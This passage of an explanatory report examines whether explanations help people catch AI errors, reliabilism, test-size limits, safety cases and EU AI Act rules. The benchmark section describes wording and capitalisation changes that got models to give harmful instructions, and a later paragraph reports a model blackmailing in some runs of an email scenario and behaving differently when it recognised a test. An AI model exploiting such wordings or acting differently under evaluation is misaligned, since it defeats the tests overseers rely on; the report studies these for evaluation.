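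The effect disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that making an estimate first had directed their attention to it. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed some participants a message saying that the apartment was unusual. People who didn't see the message again corrected the clear model less than the black box, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

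Transparency did not help these participants catch the error, even when a warning removed the harm. It did help the researchers, who noticed the model's large coefficient for bathrooms and used it to find apartments on which the model would fail. They had the time and a reason to look for faults, whereas their participants were estimating one price after another. The study covers one simple kind of model and people with no particular expertise in property, so estate agents might do better.

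In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

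According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The heat maps gave clues to such faults. For example, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
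|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased models, the clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, although the heat maps may have done nothing, slightly harmed the diagnoses or prevented a substantial part of the damage. Even a 7.2-point benefit would leave accuracy several points below the level without AI, so the data show that heat maps did not let most clinicians recognize when a biased model was wrong.

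This result is especially relevant to when confidence is justified, because the heat maps could reveal a fault by highlighting the bones. But the clinicians had to understand what the highlighting meant and then decide to disregard advice that looked plausible. In real use, fewer than half of the predictions they see would be biased, which could make them even less watchful.

Specialists gained little from a similar explanation of a model that worked well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through these stages in sequence, so part of any improvement might come from practice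 or a second look. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so most of the evidence on explanations in medical imaging is weaker.

### Explanations written by language models

Highlights and coefficients look technical, but language models explain their answers in ordinary prose, which people can read without training and which can sound just as confident when the answer is wrong. Experiments with these prose explanations are the most relevant to how people now use AI.

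In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but the researchers expected that few could solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

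Each of the five groups had 25 people. The first saw only the answers, the second saw the full chain of thought, and the third saw a summary of it, which is how several AI companies present their models' reasoning. The fourth read an argument for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. Another model had written these arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
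|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The percentages for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but people who read the full chain of thought judged just as many answers correctly. They accepted about 8 percentage points more of the right answers than people who read both sides and about 8 points more of the wrong ones, and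 these differences cancel out when half of the answers are right.

The groups are also too small to compare reliably. Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so differences of five or even ten points could be chance. The best-supported result is that no explanation came close to eliminating mistakes. In every group, people accepted about half of the wrong answers, and even in the best groups four in ten judgements were mistaken.

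Which kind of text is better also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates when the AI is wrong in only 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases. With the full chain of thought, they would accept 61 correct answers and 11 errors, and make 70 correct decisions. With arguments for and against, they would accept 54 correct answers and 9 errors, and make 65 correct decisions. Accepting two fewer errors but seven fewer correct answers is worthwhile only if accepting an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, as it often is in medicine.

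Palod and colleagues cite two other studies of language models. In one, by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations made people rely more on answers to general knowledge questions, whether or not those answers were correct. In the other, by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw answers one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency or the answer came with sources. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes people as largely sensitive to whether a model's response is consistent, but less so to whether it is correct. This makes sense because a reader can find a contradiction in the text itself, while checking a claim about chemistry takes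 knowledge or another source. Consistent text may still be wrong, so training a model to avoid contradictions without correcting its mistakes would remove one of the few signs readers use.

Making people more cautious doesn't solve the problem either. Some designers require users to wait or think before they see an explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that such measures reduce over-reliance without improving *appropriate* reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In the loan example, a warning that cut acceptance from 85% back to 70% would lead people to reject three more wrong recommendations, but also twelve more correct ones. The paper proposes evaluating justifications by whether they help people judge if an answer is correct, and finds that rewriting them with information from outside the model can make them more useful for this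 purpose.

### When explanations helped

Explanations help people catch errors when checking is easy enough. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they expect to gain by finding a mistake.

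The more accurate an AI is, the easier its explanations must be to check for checking to be worthwhile. Suppose a participant earns 50 cents for a correct answer and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. If checking reveals every mistake and shows the right answer, it gains her 10 cents on average. If she would give up 30 cents to avoid the effort of checking, she does better by accepting the AI's answer unchecked. An explanation that reduces the 30 cents to 5 makes checking worthwhile. But if the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking gains her one cent on average, and even this explanation isn't worth reading unless a mistake loses her much more than 50 cents.

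Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, for which a simulated AI suggested an exit. In a study with 340 people, explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, which people could solve with little effort. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's suggestion. In two further studies, with 340 and 286 people, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow. In another study, with 114 people, paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

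This account may explain some of the disappointing results elsewhere. An argument about an LSAT question saves the reader little work, because reading it takes about as much effort as thinking about the question. Tracing a route through a maze, by contrast, is much quicker than finding one.

Anyone can also verify the correct exit of a maze, but few real decisions have an answer that can be checked this way. A loan officer can compare the debt mentioned in a rationale with the applicant's bank records and find that the model used a wrong figure, but she can't check whether the applicant will repay. An explanation with checkable content can therefore help her find errors in the data or the reasoning, but it will not expose a prediction that goes wrong for other reasons.

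Explanations also have to contain something that people will check. Search services now often attach source links to language models' answers, and these links can reduce over-reliance. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in studies of these links open them. A short quotation beside each claim would probably make checking easier, though readers would still have to trust that the quotation is accurate and not misleading out of context.

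The reader's knowledge also matters, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Palod and colleagues found that chains of thought and their summaries helped most when participants were familiar with a problem, while arguments for and against helped most when participants doubted that they could solve it. The pneumonia project likewise depended on doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma. But the clinicians in the study of biased models and the neurosurgeons were also experts, and heat maps didn't clearly help either group. A heat map only marks a place, so the doctor has to work out what the model found there, whether it has anything to do with the disease, and how far to discount the diagnosis if it doesn't.

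## Whether testing can justify confidence without an explanation

Explanations often fail to help doctors and loan officers catch errors, so a hospital might do better to put its effort into testing. Several philosophers think that test results, together with other evidence from outside the system, can justify belief in an AI system's outputs. Ferrario and Loi leaned on a similar view when they held that tests establish reliability without explanations. The argument runs as follows:

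1. If people know that a process yields mostly correct results, they are justified in believing its results.
2. People can know this about an AI system without knowing how it works inside.
3. So people can be justified in believing an AI system's results without an explanation.

The argument comes from reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In one of Goldman's examples, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine may taste the same as a lucky cup from an unreliable one, but only the reliable machine gives you reason to expect another good cup tomorrow.

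### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London (2019) defends the argument's conclusion for medicine. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), London points out that doctors have often had no theory of why a treatment works, and sees no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

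Convincing theories have also harmed patients. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

London concludes that when people know little about the underlying causes, explainability should not come before accuracy, because patients would suffer. Suppose an opaque model detects 95% of cancers and an interpretable one detects 92%. A hospital that chose the interpretable model would miss 300 more cancers for every 10,000 patients who have the disease.

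The comparison with drugs supports confidence in opaque AI systems only if they have passed comparable tests. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, while developers often test a diagnostic model only on stored records. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) adds that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. The paper also notes that people could have built an algorithm differently, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature.

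### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for computer simulations. A simulation takes far more steps than a person can check, so scientists could never believe its results if they had to survey every step first. Goldman's theory requires only that a process be reliable, but Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons to think it is, and the methods that supply these reasons must be reliable too. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

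Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, and four indicators can show that it is:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification compares the system's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its results with data from the world. Developers could check dose-AI on textbook problems, then compare its doses with those that worked for past patients.
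- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. (This is not robustness in the sense of performance that holds when inputs change.) Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, although the share of people affected was 5% to 10% larger in one.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.* A method deserves more confidence if it has worked in earlier systems, and developers learn from failures. One notorious failure was Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
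- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose a system's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within the range they would expect. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak indicator by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but Durán and Jongsma consider it the most important one in medicine.

These indicators vary in strength from case to case. For instance, agreement between several networks is weak evidence if developers trained them all on the same X-rays, since they may all have learned to recognise the hospital rather than the disease.

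Durán (2025) argues that high accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. *Beyond transparency* gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no body of knowledge connects these with the distance between a person's eyes. Durán therefore wants three types of evidence: technical performance, a basis in established science, and scrutiny by a community that debates and replicates the results.

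Anyone who knows that the network judges faces can make this objection without looking inside it. But the chest X-ray networks were given suitable pictures and still relied on hospital markings. Experts need to know what such a network responds to before they can judge whether it has a basis in medical science. Some of the evidence for reliability may therefore have to come from explanations, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy than it looks.

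Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they list transparency as a further indicator. But they warn that the program that explains an opaque model may be opaque too, in which case a doctor who sees a heat map has no reason to believe it shows what the model did. This worry is justified, because some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. Yet by the standards of computational reliabilism, nobody needs to follow the steps of an explanation method in order to rely on it. Researchers can plant a known cause in a model and count how often the method finds it, just as they can count a model's correct diagnoses.

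Recent work in this tradition makes fairly modest claims. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) holds that a reliable system gives people "defeasible" reasons to use its outputs, which new evidence can overturn. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) models its account of reliability on medicine and likewise maintains that people can manage the risks of machine learning without making it transparent. Unlike computational reliabilism, it treats reliability in use as a separate matter.

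### Justified belief and justified action

A doctor can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it, as Durán and Jongsma themselves stress. Their example is a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as the predicted risk rises. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say they put safety first.

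A simple calculation shows why they can disagree even if they all believe the prediction. Let p be the probability of infection, b the benefit of early antibiotics to a baby who would develop it, and c the harm to a baby who would not. Giving antibiotics early is better if

p · b > (1 − p) · c

If p is 10%, a doctor who thinks b is 20 times as large as c should give the antibiotics, since 2c is more than 0.9c. A doctor who thinks b is only five times as large should wait, since 0.5c is less than 0.9c. More evidence that the 10% is correct would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how large b is relative to c.

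Véliz and colleagues agree that justified belief and justified action differ, but reply that the two are hard to separate in medicine. Even a diagnosis may depend on a view of what a normal body is. If a system recommends a course of chemotherapy, it may have weighed a longer life against pain in a way that neither doctor nor patient would choose, and if the system is opaque, they have little chance of finding out. Durán and Jongsma had argued that the problem here is a lack of choice. A system could list several treatments, with the risks and side effects added by the system or the doctor, and the patient could then choose without knowing how the algorithm works. This would solve much of the problem, although patients may still tend to choose the treatment listed first.

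Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma say reliability doesn't require transparency, but in one place call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma write that their theory does not require "opening" the algorithm, so they seem to have withdrawn the claim that transparency is necessary. They add that the list of indicators is open-ended and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. They expect doctors to understand the input data and judge whether an output is reasonable, but not to be programmers.

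Their response does not address another objection, that a system can become unreliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned, correctly, that people who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates doubtful tumours in that area as severe, so patients have unnecessary operations. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers after surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. A reliabilist could accept this as a reason for better testing. But an explanation that showed how heavily the algorithm weighted the postcode might have led someone to ask much sooner whether the factory was still open.

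### When an accurate system does not improve decisions

London's argument assumes that more accurate systems lead to better outcomes for patients. Buijsman disputes this. Laws and hospitals usually leave the final decision to a person, so a system's accuracy improves outcomes only if people follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Buijsman cites several experiments in which people did not do this. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answers of an AI that was right 86% of the time. People were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In the similar experiment that Bansal and colleagues discuss, an AI of about the same accuracy greatly improved people's judgements. Knowing a system's accuracy is evidently not enough to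 predict how well people will do with it.

A more accurate AI system can even lead people to make worse decisions. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters an AI system to help them assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time on the task. In a study of 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 did 40% better than the control group at product innovation, but 23% worse at a business problem for which the model lacked contextual information.

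These results are a good reason to doubt that accuracy is all that matters, but it is less clear whether explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that common methods such as feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement. He argues that these methods don't give people real understanding, since people who see them are hardly better at predicting what the system will do. Some explanations that make answers easier to check have helped, as with the mazes. In a study by Spatola (2024), people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw answers without explanations relied on the chatbot more, and relied on it just as much after it began to make more mistakes.

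A reliabilist can reply that one should test the person and the AI together. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) develop computational reliabilism in roughly this direction in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They hold that people can assess the reliability of beliefs based on a computer system only if they consider its users and the ethical stakes. On this view, a hospital should choose the combination of doctor, model and explanation that produces the best diagnoses in a trial. If doctors do best with an opaque model and no explanation, the experiments that Buijsman cites give no reason to add one.

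Buijsman's other argument is about correcting mistakes. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure if the bank shows her its data. But to challenge a conclusion the bank drew from correct data, she needs to know its reasoning. Developers also need to know why a system fails to fix it. They could guess why Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but other mistakes are more subtle. A trial before release doesn't measure how well people can correct the system later.

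Buijsman accepts that there is no outcome-based objection to an opaque system that improves results, and does not conclude that people should stop using opaque systems. But Buijsman holds that someone must be able to explain the final decision. On this view, an opaque model may support a doctor who can give her own reasons for a diagnosis, but it should not produce a finished diagnosis for her to approve.

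### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects black boxes, with or without an explanation attached. She wants people to build interpretable models from the start, and thinks that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices. She shares Durán and Jongsma's complaint about post hoc explanations but draws the opposite conclusion. The complaint doesn't apply to a model like the bank's scorecard, which needs no second program to explain it.

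Durán and Jongsma object that interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. If such models are less accurate, Rudin's proposal would harm patients, as London fears. But *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Buijsman cites four empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

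The pneumonia project supports both sides. Its readable model from the 1990s predicted clearly worse than the neural networks, but a readable model built two decades later slightly outperformed a random forest. So the loss of accuracy may depend on how much work people have put into readable models. This is most plausible for tables of data, where each column means something. Rudin also gives examples from computer vision, but nobody has built an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does.

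Where there is a trade-off, test accuracy alone doesn't settle which model is better. Suppose an opaque model is right 92% of the time in tests and an interpretable one 90%. Suppose also that the opaque model may rely on a shortcut that works in the test data but not in the clinic, where its accuracy would then be 70%. If q is the probability of such a shortcut, its expected accuracy in the clinic is

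92% − q · 22%

This is lower than 90% if q is more than about 9%. The calculation assumes that doctors would find and remove any shortcut by reading the interpretable model, as they did with asthma. It also assumes that the hospital cannot test for the shortcut. If the hospital can first test the opaque model at several other hospitals, q may fall well below 9%, and the opaque model would then be the better choice.

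### How many cases a test needs

The reliabilist argument depends on whether people can show that a system is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 independent cases without a failure, by the same 3/n bound that limited what an auditor could learn from 50 explanations. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 cases. A hospital that does 20 brain scans a day would take more than four years to collect 30,000.

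Enough testing is feasible for many purposes. Several hospitals can pool their scans, for example. But it isn't feasible when the harm is very rare. Suppose people would accept one fatal failure of a control system in a billion hours of operation. Testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand copies running day and night over 340 years. If the developers change the software before then, the earlier hours no longer count in full unless someone can show that the change makes no difference.

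A count of failures also leaves out how bad they are. Two versions of dose-AI might each give a wrong dose once in 1,000 cases. If the first is wrong by 5% and the second by a factor of ten, they are equally reliable in Goldman's sense, but the first is much safer.

The cases must come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Let s be the share of future cases that are unlike any in the test. The test provides no information about these, so in the worst case the system fails in all of them. The upper bound on the failure rate is then

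(1 − s) · 3/n + s

With 30,000 cases and s = 1%, the bound is about 1.01%, about a hundred times the bound from the test alone. Testing ten times as many cases of the old kind would barely change it. To lower the bound, testers have to include the new kinds of cases or have some other reason to believe the system will handle them the same way.

### Language models and safety benchmarks

A language model's conditions of use are hard to specify because people can type anything. Developers often test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or requests with a rule for scoring the answers. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators cannot rely on benchmarks for assurance that a model is safe.

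The researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a public safety benchmark, such as a request for advice on smuggling drugs. A model passes if it refuses. They wrote each request in 20 ways, keeping the harmful content but slightly changing the formatting or surrounding words, and sent every version to 11 models. Another model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least 5% between the best and worst wording, and for one it differed by 20%. Sometimes changing a few characters, such as using capitals instead of lowercase letters, was enough to make a model give instructions instead of refusing.

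The best and worst of 20 scores will differ somewhat by chance, but the team also compared the wordings in pairs and found significant differences in about a quarter of the pairs for the median model. The models were fairly small and are now old, so current ones may be less sensitive to wording. Benchmarks that use a single wording are inadequate, but the experiment doesn't show that all benchmarks are. The researchers found the weakness by testing, which suggests that developers should test many wordings of each request.

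However, even a much larger benchmark would give limited assurance against someone who searches for a way to get a harmful answer. With 30 independent formatting choices, each with two options, a single request has about a billion versions. Testing a random sample of these can show that harmful answers are rare for people who aren't trying to get one. But if one version in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, a program that tries versions at random will find one after about 1,000 attempts on average.

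Stanovsky and colleagues compare benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them at lower speeds, because they know how speed and construction affect the result. Nobody has a similar theory of language models, so nobody knows which untested requests a test result applies to. Understanding how a system works can therefore let people extend a test result to cases they didn't try. An explanation of a single output rarely allows this. Engineers need an account of how the system behaves in general, or a proof like the ones for ACAS Xu, which covered every input in a range without explaining the system's decisions.

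A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the email scenario described earlier, Claude's 180 runs without blackmail would normally give an upper bound of 3/180, or about 1.7%, on the blackmail rate. But the rate was about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake". This shows that the bound could be wrong by a large factor, although 7% isn't the rate in real use either, since suppressing the patterns is itself an unusual condition. Thousands more runs of the same scenario would not correct the bound, because they would all look like a test.

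In such cases people need evidence other than test results. They can compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use, make the tests harder to recognise, or examine the model's internal activity, as the researchers did.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power faced the problem of rare failures long before AI. They combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into *claims* about the system, *evidence* such as test results, and *arguments* for why the evidence supports the claims. Safety cases usually split a main claim into smaller ones.

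A hospital that wants to use dose-AI might claim that the system is acceptably safe for calculating the doses of its adult patients, as long as a pharmacist checks each dose. Part of its safety case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 recent cases with no dangerous dose | Empirical |
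| Pharmacists miss fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous doses | 60 planted errors, all caught | Empirical |
| No dose above a fixed maximum reaches a patient | A proof about the simple program that controls the pump | Formal |
| The model does not depend on a quirk of the old records | Attributions, confirmed by editing records | Mechanistic |
| The hospital would notice if the model got worse | Monthly checks of doses and side effects | Operational |

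Dividing the claim can greatly reduce the testing. If the model suggests a dangerous dose in at most 1 in 1,000 cases and pharmacists miss at most 1 in 20 of those, at most 1 in 20,000 patients gets a dangerous dose. To show this directly, the hospital would need 60,000 cases without a failure, instead of 3,000 cases and 60 planted errors. (The confidence is somewhat lower, at least 90%, because either of the two 95% bounds could be wrong.)

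This saving depends on pharmacists catching the model's real errors as often as the planted ones. If the model's worst errors occur when it misjudges a patient's kidney function, the doses may look normal and pharmacists may miss half of them. The upper limit on the share of patients who get a dangerous dose would then be 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 20,000. An explanation of how the model goes wrong can help the hospital plant realistic errors. The explanation supports one step of the argument that dose-AI is safe, but it doesn't establish that conclusion, which rests mostly on other evidence.

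Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. Explanations belong mainly to the mechanistic family. In their view, engineers currently cannot give a causal interpretation of the internal mechanisms of large neural networks, so a safety case for a language model cannot rely on tracing each behaviour to a component, as a traditional safety case might.

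Lee and colleagues also describe other ways AI doesn't fit traditional safety cases. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they cannot list all hazards in advance. Often nobody knows the right answers to test the system against, and a safety case can then only argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That may be a low standard, because those may never have been certified either. A firm may also change its language model without telling the companies that build on it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update a safety case continually with results from tests and monitoring. Their templates help people organise an argument but do not ensure that the evidence for it is strong.

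In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that a safety case can turn into mere paperwork, especially when AI tools write much of it. Reviewers may mistake a fluent document for a sound one, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes that everyone with a role in the decision write a "Personal Understanding Statement" explaining what they understand about the system and its risks, so that others can challenge it. The proposal is at an early stage and might produce more documents that nobody reads closely.

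Bloomfield asks for an understanding of the system's behaviour, the evidence, the assumptions and the remaining risks. The hospital director who approves dose-AI could have this understanding without being able to explain a single dose. She would have to know, for example, that the argument depends on pharmacists catching errors and fails if the hospital halves their number.

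## What current laws require on explanation and on safety

A safety case for dose-AI is meant for the people who decide whether the hospital may use it. The law may also entitle a patient to know why she got a particular dose, or an applicant to know why the bank refused her, whether or not the system is safe. Comparing legal rules on AI therefore requires checking who owes an explanation, to whom and for what purpose, and whether a separate rule covers accuracy or safety.

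### What the EU AI Act demands of providers

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, for example in hiring or credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices are. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If a bank buys its credit model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

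*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider owes this transparency to the deployer, such as a bank, and not to the applicant. Most of the article concerns the instructions that come with the system. These must state the system's tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

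The instructions must cover the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The duty to state the level of accuracy has no such qualification. Article 13 therefore seems to permit an opaque model as long as the deployer knows what the output means and how far to rely on it. The back-office employee in Zednik's example has to know that 0.794 means a fairly high risk, and she would learn this from good instructions.

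Article 14 requires human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must deliver the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

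Under Article 14, the purpose of understanding is safety, so the loan officer or the doctor should understand the system in order to catch its mistakes. The article requires making it possible for people to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require showing that they actually resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also describes how responsibility for dealing with this bias is divided unequally between providers and deployers.

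Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans for this purpose. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must, as far as possible, prevent biased outputs from feeding back into later decisions. The provider must also take appropriate measures against manipulated training data and adversarial examples. The article does not mention explanations or give figures for an "appropriate" level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

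Article 9, on risk management, connects these duties. Providers must first reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible, then control any that remain. They must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The order of these measures is close to that in the ISO/IEC guide on safety, under which a warning does not replace a safer design.

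A provider has to meet all of these requirements. A scorecard that is easy to read but hardly better than chance at predicting repayment would break the rules, and so would a very accurate model without proper instructions.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble lists poor robustness or accuracy and a lack of transparency as separate risks of AI systems. But the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for some products if other EU product laws protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. This condition compares levels of protection, so it is unclear whether a strict testing rule for medical devices could replace a transparency requirement. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements are affected.

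### The affected person's right under Article 86

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The deployer must explain what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

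This is less than an account of how the model computed her score. The bank might tell her that the score normally determines the outcome unless a loan officer objects, that no officer objected, and that the bank refused her because of her income and her short time in the job. The article does not specify how the bank should identify the main elements. If the bank takes them from a table of SHAP values, the explanation can go wrong in all the ways SHAP can.

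The article's purpose is to give affected persons a basis for exercising their rights, according to the passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, likewise wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for businesses from Austria's Sozialministerium, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. This purpose has nothing to do with accuracy, and the applicant has the right however accurate the bank's model is.

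The article also leaves out some safety-critical systems. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it gives patients no right to an explanation when a hospital uses an AI medical device that falls under Annex I. Within Annex III, it excludes critical infrastructure, where AI systems serve as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For these systems, the Act relies on the duties of providers and deployers.

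The Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. It changed the dates only for the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date in Article 113 still applies to it.

| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13, 14 and 15 for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
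| Articles 13, 14 and 15 for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The EU said the delay happened because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were the national authorities that supervise providers.

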